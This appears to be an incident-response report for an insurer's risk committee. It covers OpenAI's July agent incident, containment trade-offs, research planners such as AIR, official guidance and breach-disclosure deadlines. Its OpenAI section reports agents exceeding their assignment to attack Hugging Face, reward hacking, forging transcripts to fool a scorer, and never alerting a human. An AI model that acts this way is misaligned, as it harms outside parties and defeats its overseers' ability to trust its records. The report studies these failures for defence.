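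The delay was 23 days, counted from the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The on-call staff knew about a message board in June, but according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or see its significance in early July. OpenAI now estimates, with hindsight, that its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though someone would still have had to act on the alert.

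### Why the agents did it

In an early account in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation and calls the behavior reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. They did not submit them because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by the wrong method. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes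 they already had.

Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no proper solution. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents often noted that attacking an outside company was beyond their assignment. One wrote down its reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

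The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they had only been trying to get answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on keeping answer files out of reach. If impossible tasks drove them to look for ways to cheat, removing those tasks and giving agents an approved way to report failure should matter more. The insurer could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Its agent might be instructed to settle every claim by Sunday night while a repair firm's system denies it a file it needs.

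The incident also fits more than one row of the first table. The agents took actions they had not been told to take, but OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials and a server with undiscovered flaws. The agents used those valid credentials to create the early message board, without breaking into anything. Agents that arrived later found assignments from other agents on the board and may have treated them as instructions. This resembles manipulation, although no human outsider was behind it.

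July's events provide little evidence of how often a claims agent would do anything similar. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some could work for days. In its preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers receive. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure. The problems with evidence are more relevant to ordinary companies, since many also run agents under shared accounts and rely on transcripts to see what the agents did.

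Some of those transcripts were false. Because the agents expected a scorer to read them, they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, or to replace the result. Wijk and colleagues found such changes in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may refer to different records. It is safer for the insurer to assume that an agent with enough access could alter its own transcript, so somebody should compare important entries with a separate log.

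### Using an assistant to read the records

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not have read all the material themselves, because many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol as an assistant and estimate that its work would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's usual prices.

The researchers began by describing a type of behaviour, such as trying to evade a security check. The assistant then went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from one to five. Another copy of the assistant read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote a summary. The researchers checked extracts by hand where they could. They ran 12 of these searches on the full set of transcripts.

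The insurer could use the same method on a smaller scale. An assistant could search the weekend's sessions for documents with text addressed to an AI system, failed transfers that the agent then tried another way, and exports that no claim required, then list the results in time order. The transcripts from OpenAI had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could make it look as if the agent opened a planted document after the transfer it caused.

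The assistant made other mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered transcripts. The assistant also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. A second copy of the assistant suggested that the first copy might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

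Another problem was that the assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. If possible, the insurer should have a model from another developer read the claims agent's records, so that the two models are less likely to share blind spots.

Random sampling revealed the largest gap, which was missing evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and had the assistant look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the assistant could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated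 that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the assistant traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged collection. The researchers needed this fuller set to discover that agents had successfully altered some transcripts.

People need to do some of this sampling themselves, because an assistant that misreads a kind of behaviour may misread it again when it checks its own work. Suppose the insurer's assistant clears 8,000 sessions from the weekend. If analysts read 100 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the assistant missed problems in fewer than 3% of the sessions. But 3% is 240 sessions, and a single session could have sent all the missing records. An analyst should also read every session that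 was running when the transfer began, whatever the assistant concluded about it.

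## How can AI help compare ways to contain the damage?

On Monday morning, the insurer has to decide what to stop before it knows why 210,000 records left its claims database. An AI assistant can list the options, trace what each would interrupt and calculate which is cheapest under different assumptions. But the insurer's managers have to supply those assumptions, because they know what a delayed claim or a day without the claims service costs.

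### From mild steps to severe ones

The four usual steps on a company network, from mildest to most severe, are as follows.

| Network step | Cost | Reversibility | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one machine | That machine's work stops | Minutes | Small if the machine stays on; switching it off erases its memory |
| Reset credentials | Staff and software lose access until they get new ones | Hours | Logs survive, but a thief learns that somebody has noticed |
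| Disconnect a site | Every service there that needs the network stops | Hours, plus time to clear the backlog | Logs may stop reaching the central store |
| Halt operations | The company stops serving customers | Days, because systems have to restart in the right order | Large if staff switch servers off |

An agent needs a separate list, because staff can limit what it may do as well as where it runs.

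| Agent step | Cost | Reversibility | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Some tasks fail or need a person | Minutes | The agent keeps producing records, including of what it tries next |
| Pause | Work queues up | Minutes, if the software saved the agent's place | Small, on the same condition |
| Revoke credentials | Anything that shares the agent's account also loses access | Hours | Other systems log the agent's failed attempts |
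| Roll back to an earlier version | The company loses recent changes | Easy only if staff copied the current version | Overwrites the version that failed, unless staff copied it |
| Shut down | People take over all the work | Days, after a rebuild and tests | May erase working memory and temporary machines |

The order is only approximate. If the claims agent shares its account with the payment system, revoking the account's credentials could cause more disruption than shutting the agent down.

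Rolling back also requires a version the company knows is safe. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the Australian government, recommends kill switches and rollback to restore the last known safe state. Thursday's version would be safe if the problem was a Friday update that changed the address of the insurer's backup store, but if the agent followed instructions in a planted document, Thursday's version would probably follow them too. Rolling back the agent also can't recover records that have already left the company.

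Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends drawing up a decision tree for containment before an incident, including what the company can isolate without breaking production and "the cost of doing nothing". An assistant could draft most of this from the insurer's system inventory, and the people who run each system could correct it in a quiet week.

### Why stopping one machine may not stop an agent

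The claims agent runs on more than one machine. Its language model may run on a vendor's servers, while the software that carries out the model's instructions runs in the insurer's cloud account and reaches the database, email and file-transfer services over the network. If the team isolates the server that runs this software, the cloud service may start another copy elsewhere, and any transfer the agent has already handed to another service will still finish.

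ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop raised the same problem. They found that isolating a single host may not be enough, and that credential revocation and "authorization-scoped containment" need more attention. This kind of containment blocks everything the agent has permission to do, in every service, whichever machine the request comes from.

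Even that can fail if services keep using old permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, describes a customer-support agent that received broad access at start-up. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent keeps using stored approvals to reach functions that should require a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the claims agent works this way, narrowing its permissions at eight o'clock may have no effect until somebody restarts it. The team should try a forbidden action from the agent's account and confirm that it fails.

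Agents can also create other agents and give them tasks, or produce output that other agents rely on without checking. So the insurer needs a list of the work that the claims agent has delegated since Saturday. An assistant could compile this list from the logs much faster than a person could.

Some of that work may have already gone outside the company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, separates systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share and those on the open internet. A company can stop the whole system by itself if it governs every agent, but not once its agents deal with other companies' agents. For example, pausing the insurer's claims agent won't cancel an order or delete a customer's file that a builder's agent has already received. The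 insurer has to phone the builder, and it helps if their contract already requires the builder to act on the call.

The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the October guidance in TechRadar also objects that its list of layers to monitor omits identities and access tokens, the digital passes that let software use an account. He sells security services and may benefit from this criticism, but deployed agents do act through these tokens. The guidance does tell operators to revoke any credentials an agent has accessed, which includes tokens.

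### Comparing expected losses

The simplest way to compare the options is by expected loss, *c* + *ph*, where *c* is the cost of the option, *p* is the probability that harm will continue unless somebody stops it, and *h* is the harm that would remain under that option.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the claims agent could cause another $50 million of damage before the investigation ends on Wednesday. Pausing it for two days would delay 8,000 claims at a cost of $25 each, or $200,000 in total. It would also leave up to $5 million at risk, because a thief with the account's password could continue causing damage without the agent. Halting the whole claims service would remove the remaining risk but cost $1.5 million.

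| Option | Expected loss ($m) | If *p* = 5% | If *p* = 20% | If *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent on | 50*p* | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Pause the agent | 0.2 + 5*p* | 0.45 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Halt the claims service | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Leaving the agent on costs the same as pausing it when 50*p* = 0.2 + 5*p*, or *p* is about 0.44%. Pausing costs the same as halting when 0.2 + 5*p* = 1.5, or *p* = 26%. Pausing therefore costs the least when *p* is between 0.44% and 26%.

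This range is more useful to the committee than a precise probability. If the head of security puts *p* at 5% and an outside specialist puts it at 20%, both should still recommend a pause. If the specialist says 40%, the disagreement matters and the committee should ask for the evidence behind it. Directors can ask an assistant to calculate these thresholds, but they should be much more wary of asking it for *p*, since a language model can produce a confident percentage without any evidence.

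The $50 million is also a guess. If the possible loss were $20 million and pausing still prevented 90% of it, pausing would be best for any *p* between about 1.1% and 65%. At $100 million, the range would be about 0.22% to 13%. So if the managers can agree only that the loss lies between $20 million and $100 million, pausing is still best for any *p* between about 1.1% and 13%.

Leaving out an option can do more harm than a poor estimate. The insurer could both pause the agent and revoke its credentials, so that a stolen password stops working. If this cost $0.3 million and left $1 million at risk, its expected loss would be 0.3 + *p* million dollars. That is never more than $1.3 million, so halting the service would not be the best choice whatever the value of *p*. A tired team at eight in the morning might well overlook this combination, and asking an assistant for more options takes almost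 no effort.

Expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain loss of $500,000, which would be wrong for a company that $50 million would bankrupt. It also leaves out the losses of customers whose bank details are stolen, unless somebody includes them in *h*. Directors may reasonably choose a more cautious option for either reason, and they can use the calculation to estimate how much that caution costs.

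### What another hour of evidence is worth

At nine o'clock, the security team may ask for another hour with the logs before the decision. Waiting makes sense only if what the team finds could change that decision. Suppose the choice is again between the original three options and *p* is 5%. If checking the logs could only move *p* to between 2% and 15%, the insurer would pause the agent whatever the team found, so it should pause the agent now.

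Now suppose *p* is 20%. The check would give a suspicious result in 90% of cases where harm is continuing and in 20% of cases where it isn't. The chance of a suspicious result is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%. A suspicious result would raise *p* to about 53% and make halting the best option. A clean result would lower *p* to about 3%, and the insurer would pause the agent.

If the $50 million of damage builds up evenly over 48 hours, leaving the agent on for the hour has an expected cost of about $208,000. But data theft often happens quickly, so the table also covers a case where a quarter of the damage occurs in the first hour.

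| What the insurer does | Expected loss if damage is even ($m) | Expected loss if a quarter falls in the first hour ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the agent and skips the check | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Leaves the agent on during the check, then chooses | 0.95 | 3.22 |
| Pauses the agent during the check, then chooses | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The check is worth doing in both cases, provided the insurer pauses the agent first. Managers who ask for more evidence before acting often want to leave everything running while they look. A pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so the insurer can gather the evidence without the risk of leaving the agent running.

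### A planner that simulates its own advice

Researchers have also tried to automate the choice of response steps. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) presents a planner built around a fairly small language model, DeepSeek-R1-14B. The researchers trained the model further on 68,000 examples that paired incident logs with suitable responses. During a new incident, the software searches outside databases for any known vulnerabilities and suspicious addresses found in the logs, so that the model has information newer than its training data.

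The planner tracks a response with six yes-or-no questions: whether the team has contained the attack, established its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, closed the weakness and restored the service. At the start, every answer is no. The model proposes three possible actions and simulates each one three times. In each simulation, it predicts which answers would change to yes, proposes the next action, and continues until all six are yes. The planner then picks the action with the fewest steps to recovery on average.

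Comparing simulated recovery times is meant to filter out hallucinated actions, which Hammar and colleagues define as actions that make no progress towards recovery. A useless action wastes a step, so its simulated recovery should take longer. If the model proposed a useless action 30% of the time and its three proposals were independent, all three would be useless in 2.7% of cases.

The filter works only as well as the simulations, which come from the same model as the proposals. If the model wrongly believes that blocking one address will stop an attack, it may both propose the block and predict that it works. Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner will choose a useful action when at least one is on offer and *δ* > 2*ηJ*(*K* + 1). The smallest number of steps that a useful action saves is *δ*, while *η* is the model's prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 2. *J* and *K* are the longest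 expected recovery times, in reality and in the simulation. (The proof also assumes enough simulations for the averages to be accurate.)

To meet this condition when recovery takes 13 steps and a useful action saves one, *η* must be below about 0.003, so the predictions must be almost perfect. In the tests, adding more proposals reduced useless actions more slowly than the theory predicted. Hammar and colleagues take this as a sign that the conditions did not fully hold, which they attribute to running only three simulations per action.

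They tested the planner on logs from 25 recorded incidents and five false alarms, and compared its actions with a correct response to each.

| System | Average steps to recovery | Useless actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 13.5 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Planner without simulations | 20.9 | 15.9% | 7.8% |
| Planner without extra training | 25.7 | 20.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
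| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The simulations helped. The planner needed 17% fewer steps than Gemini 2.5 and 22% fewer than o3. It also had fewer failed recoveries than Gemini, but that difference was within the margin of error. The general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

This study measures "recovery time" in steps rather than hours, with a penalty for unnecessary steps. In one example, ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment) has infected a server. The correct response has six steps: disconnecting the server, looking for other infected machines, copying the disk, wiping it, upgrading the old operating system and restoring the data from a backup. Copying the disk before wiping it preserves the evidence, which counts in a plan's favor under the planner's third question.

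But disconnecting one server and closing an entire claims service would each count as one step. The planner would choose to close the service if that saved a step later, even if closing it cost $1.5 million. Hammar and colleagues suggest adding other measures in future work and say that, in most cases, people should check the planner's actions before carrying them out. For now, the insurer could use such a planner to suggest steps and their order, then add its own costs.

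### AIR, a system for agents' mistakes

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system for handling incidents that an AI agent itself causes. The system follows written rules, each with three parts. The trigger names a tool, such as the one the agent uses to run code. The check describes an incident in ordinary language, for example that a copy of a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. The remedy sets out how to contain the problem and repair the damage, in this case by deleting the copy and making sure no others remain.

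Each time the agent uses a tool named in a trigger, it decides from the result whether the check describes what just happened. If so, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans before they start. At the insurer, a rule might apply after every file transfer and suspend the agent if the destination isn't on the list of approved addresses.

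Xiao and colleagues gave risky tasks to three agents that all used GPT-5. They counted only tasks in which the agent caused an incident, and people judged the results.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Average time to detect and respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that were reversible | 17 seconds |
| Does simulated household tasks | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 31 seconds |
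| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 38 seconds |

In the first row, only 122 of the coding agent's incidents were reversible. The other 445, or 78%, belonged to categories that the researchers treated as irreversible, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. AIR checks each action after the agent has completed it, so if the claims agent exports 210,000 records in one transfer, AIR can stop only the next transfer.

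The new rules prevented repeat incidents. When the coding agent ran the same 100 tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 in the first run to 6 in the second and none in the third. Because the tasks didn't change, this is better evidence that AIR blocks repeats of earlier mistakes than that it would block new ones.

The study also gives some evidence on whether automated responders intervene too readily. AIR did not stop any of 85 safe tasks, 50 in the simulated household and 35 in the browser. The household tasks closely resembled the risky ones (for instance, putting a potato in the microwave instead of a fork), which makes the result more convincing. But zero out of 85 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, which could mean 140 wrongly stopped claims a day at the insurer. Only 8 of the 35 browser tasks succeeded, and some of the others may have failed before reaching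 a step that could raise a false alarm. The checks also made safe tasks take 40–44% longer.

AIR missed 28 of the 757 incidents. People had written its remedies beforehand, so we can't tell from the test whether a model choosing its own remedies would halt a whole service when a pause would be enough.

Written remedies made a large difference, which supports deciding on containment steps in advance. Without them, when the agent had to work out its own response, the share of detected incidents it successfully repaired fell from 92% to 81% in the household setting and from 98% to 77% in the browser. Responses also took about 30% longer. GPT-5 could write usable rules itself, but some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file, so somebody should read such rules before relying on them.

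The main weakness of AIR for a company like the insurer is that the agent checks and repairs its own work. That may be enough for accidental errors, but it would be a poor defence against agents like those in OpenAI's July incident, some of which altered their own transcripts. The insurer should run the check in separate software, under an account the claims agent can't use.

### Official advice on stopping and restarting

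The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 has two practices for responding to an incident and one for recovery. Under the first response practice, as the National Law Review summarises it, operators should preserve the model, its surrounding software and the logs as evidence, including records of actions that the system rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Operators should also investigate whether similar agents were involved or have the same weakness.

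Under the other response practice, software should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. Staff then revoke the credentials the agents accessed, rebuild any compromised systems and remove anything that would let the activity resume, such as a backdoor or a hidden communication channel. If one copy of the claims agent leaked the records, the insurer should pause every copy, even those whose logs look normal.

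The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitoring outages or tampering. For the insurer, this means the claims agent should stop when its monitoring stops, because the security team could not otherwise tell a failed monitor from a weekend without incidents.

Besides a rebuild and tests of the controls, the recovery practice calls for operators to patch or report the weaknesses the agent exploited, and to confirm that its permission limits and restrictions on outgoing connections work. Developers whose models misbehave during training also need to avoid recovery procedures that teach the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better.

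The guidance does not specify who in senior leadership must accept the risk of a restart, so the insurer could sensibly have its chief executive approve restarts, using evidence from someone outside the claims department. The risk committee could reserve the decision for itself when the cause is unknown, because then no test can show that the company has fixed it.

The six agencies' earlier guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is more cautious about using agents at all. It advises organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never broad or unrestricted access. An agent that reads customers' bank details and can export a whole claims database goes against that advice. Until standards mature, the agencies also want companies to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by ASIS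 International, an association of security professionals).

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the system is designed. If the insurer had held every outgoing file of more than 100 records for an hour before releasing it, the 210,000 records would have been waiting in a queue on Saturday night, where a person or a rule like AIR's could have stopped them. Repair firms would barely notice the delay, since they normally receive one customer's file at a time.

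### Which steps need no approval?

The strongest argument for letting software act without asking for approval is speed. Hammar and colleagues note that a delay of a few minutes can let ransomware encrypt systems or spread to others. AIR detected and responded to incidents in under a minute on average, while the insurer's committee cannot meet before noon. People may also hesitate after seeing a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the test continue in June.

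Automatic steps should be narrow, minimally disruptive and easy to reverse. Pausing an agent, narrowing its permissions and isolating a single machine usually qualify. Revoking credentials qualifies if the agent has its own account. People should decide whether to disconnect a site or halt operations, because of the disruption, and whether to roll back or permanently shut down an agent, because either can destroy evidence. They should also approve every restart, since an automatic restart could repeat the failure and waiting for approval only adds delay.

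In the earlier example, pausing the agent was worthwhile if *p* was above 0.44%, so an automatic pause would pay for itself even if only one alarm in about 225 were real. But each two-day pause costs $200,000, and a company with several false alarms a month would soon turn automatic pausing off. If an analyst can clear a false alarm within an hour, the pause costs only about $4,000. The insurer should therefore approve automatic pauses only if somebody is on duty to review them, including at weekends.

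The case against automatic containment is strongest where stopping an agent is dangerous. An agent that halts halfway through a payment run may leave some customers paid twice and others not at all, and an agent that controls equipment may need to bring it to a safe state first. Attackers can also exploit automatic steps. Anyone who learns that a certain phrase in a claim document pauses the agent can file a claim containing that phrase and stop the insurer's claims service whenever they like.

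The disruption a step causes can also change after the committee has approved it. Pausing the agent delays 4,000 claims a day in an ordinary week, but after a major storm it could delay 20,000, many from families who can't live in their homes. The committee should state in its authorisation the volume of claims it is assuming. Above that volume, the software could block bulk exports automatically and leave the agent running, while the head of security decides whether to pause it.

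## Which disclosure duties apply, and when do their deadlines start?

Legal deadlines are running while the insurer's managers decide what to stop. The first could expire on Monday evening, before anyone knows whether a thief, a planted document or the claims agent's own error caused the 210,000 records to be sent out. An assistant can help the lawyers track these deadlines, but published tests give little reason to let it decide alone which laws apply.

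### Four events that can start a deadline

Many deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, according to *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (2026).

Laws differ in how certain a company must be that an incident has occurred before the reporting deadline starts. In India, a company has six hours from "noticing" certain cyber incidents to report them to the national response team, CERT-In, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. In the United States, the deadline under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will start when a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, though the implementing rule is still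 pending. According to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*, this standard requires some factual basis but not a confirmed conclusion.

At 07:40, the insurer's team knew only that the records had gone to an unrecognised address, which might have been a new backup store. By 09:00, it had confirmed that the address belonged to neither the insurer nor any of its suppliers. The insurer could reasonably say it discovered the leak at 09:00, though a cautious lawyer would count the deadline from 07:40.

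Other deadlines start when a firm classifies the incident. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to classify an incident against set criteria, such as how many clients it affects and what data it exposes. If the firm classifies the incident as major, it must tell its supervisor within a few hours of that decision.

Listed companies report material cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of the US Form 8-K. BCLP's *Cyber-Ready Boards* (2026) gives the filing deadline as four business days after the company decides the incident is material. The company therefore has some control over when the deadline starts, but the rule requires it to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

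Finally, harm to a person, or a high risk of it, can trigger a duty to disclose. If a breach puts people at high risk, GDPR requires the company to tell them without undue delay. Leaked bank details could well meet that test, whatever caused the leak.

Some serious agent failures involve none of these events. Suppose the claims agent rejected valid claims for a week without losing any data or causing an outage. In many countries, the only channels for reporting such a failure are those designed for data breaches, outages or suspicious transactions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns that an AI incident outside those categories "may activate no duty at all, however severe its consequences". The insurer might still have to compensate customers, but it might not have to file an incident report.

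### Who has to report what

The table shows the main regimes as of late November 2026. Rows marked with an asterisk are unconfirmed and may not reflect later amendments, so a company's lawyers should check them against the current official texts before anyone relies on them.

| Regime | Who must report | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | US-listed companies | A finding that a cyber incident is material | 4 business days | The public, through Form 8-K | In force |
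| CIRCIA | Larger companies in 16 critical sectors | Reasonable belief that a serious incident occurred; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Enacted in 2022, but reporting duties not yet in force |
| GDPR | Companies that handle personal data covered by EU law | Awareness of a breach; high risk to people | 72 hours; without undue delay | Data protection authority; the people affected | In force |
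| NIS2* | Companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National cyber authority | In force through national laws |
| DORA* | EU financial firms | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Financial supervisor | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73* | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A link between the system and a serious incident, such as a death | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authority or the EU's AI Office | Applies, but related rules do not yet |
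| California SB 53* | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | State authorities | In force |
| New York RAISE Act* | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Learning of a safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The first five regimes can bind an ordinary company that uses agents, while the last three bind AI developers. The insurer bought its claims agent, so it will not normally have a duty under the California or New York laws after an incident. The insurer would be a provider under the AI Act if it developed a high-risk system and put it into use under its own name. Some companies that build their own agents may overlook this.

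Item 1.05 can also apply when nobody attacked the company, because the SEC, the US securities regulator, defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises a company's information or systems. The claims agent had permission to export records, but the transfer could qualify as an incident if nobody at the insurer had authorised this particular export.

CIRCIA is the hardest US entry to interpret because the final rule implementing it is still unpublished. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. Financial services is one of the 16 sectors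 covered, so the insurer will probably have to comply. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date and describes an exception for companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA shares information.

The EU changed the dates in its AI Act this year through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

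A duty to report incidents in high-risk systems therefore applies before most of the rules for those systems. It isn't clear how authorities will enforce it in the meantime, so providers would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Companies that only use high-risk systems will also have duties under the postponed rules, including telling the provider about serious incidents.

### From Monday morning to the following Tuesday

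Suppose 12,000 of the insurer's 210,000 missing records belong to customers of its licensed subsidiary in Ireland. The parent company is listed in New York. The subsidiary classifies the incident as major at 15:00 on Monday, and the parent's disclosure committee finds it material at 15:00 on Wednesday. All times are in New York time.

| Time | Event or deadline | What the insurer knows |
|---|---|---|
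| Monday 09:00 | The team confirms the leak, and GDPR's 72 hours begin | Roughly how many records left, but not why |
| Monday 15:00 | The subsidiary classifies the incident as major | Which customers it probably affects |
| Monday 19:00 | The first DORA notice is due* | The cause is still unknown |
| Wednesday 15:00 | The disclosure committee finds the incident material | No sign of a thief, but the agent's reason is uncertain |
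| Thursday 09:00 | The GDPR notice is due | Possibly still not the cause |
| Thursday 19:00 | The second DORA report is due, if the subsidiary filed the first at 19:00 on Monday* | More about the effects, and perhaps the cause |
| The following Tuesday | The Form 8-K is due | Probably the cause, but not the full cost |

Thursday is the first business day after the finding of materiality and Tuesday is the fourth, so the filing is due on Tuesday. If the intervening Monday were a federal holiday, the filing would be due on Wednesday. If CIRCIA's reporting duties were in force and the insurer had formed a reasonable belief at 09:00 on Monday, it would also have to report to CISA by 09:00 on Thursday.

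The first DORA notice and the GDPR notice may therefore both be due before the insurer has established the facts. The GDPR notice covers the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the measures the company has taken or proposes. A company can supply missing details later, so the insurer can report 12,000 affected customers on Thursday and say that it is still investigating the cause. It should not guess that a hacker took the records just to complete the form.

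The insurer also has to tell the Irish customers if the leak puts them at high risk. That duty has no fixed deadline, so it is easy to postpone while the team works on notices that have one. The risk committee could ask on Monday who will decide whether to tell these customers, and when that person will decide. It should ask the same about US customers, since state breach laws set their own deadlines.

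The Form 8-K allows more time than the European notices, but it reaches investors, journalists and possibly the thief. If the insurer decides to make a public statement before it has to, the statement should match what it has already told the regulators.

### The dispute over the SEC rule

Five US banking and securities associations, including SIFMA, the main trade association for securities firms, asked the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. They renewed the request in April 2026 in *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (SIFMA, 2026). Their main objection is that the rule can force a company to publicly disclose an attack that is still going on. This could warn the attackers that the company has noticed them and invite others to exploit the same weakness.

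The associations also say that banks already have at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements, which let agencies help with the defence before an incident becomes public. They add that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless the victims pay. If a company's early account turns out to be wrong, shareholders' lawyers may use it in court, and an insurer may use it to refuse a claim.

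The rule allows a delay if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. But SIFMA considers the exception too narrow, because the company has to give an agency such as the FBI detailed information when it knows least about the attack, and the government has to decide within the same four business days.

Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America and two other groups oppose repeal. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists their joint letter, dated 17 July 2025. The strongest reason to keep the rule is its deadline. Without Item 1.05, companies could still report a hack under Item 8.01 of the same form, but that item is optional and has no fixed deadline. Regulation FD, which the associations cite as another safeguard, stops a company from telling some investors before others but doesn't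 require it to tell anyone.

Companies would also have to cover material incidents in their regular reports, but those reports may become less frequent. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file one semiannual report instead of three quarterly ones, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). If the SEC adopted that proposal and rescinded Item 1.05, investors might wait more than six months to learn about some hacks.

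The filing figures can support either side. SIFMA counts about 50 cyber filings under Item 8.01 since May 2024 and says filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025. The associations conclude that companies don't need a separate item. But in May 2024 an SEC official reminded companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents, which should have led them to report less serious ones under Item 8.01. The figures can't show whether companies would report material hacks as quickly without a deadline.

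The associations' argument about confusion is stronger. Some companies filed under Item 1.05 before they had finished judging materiality, or while saying they expected no material effect. Clearer guidance might fix that without repeal. A simpler way to delay disclosure during an active attack would address part of the security objection.

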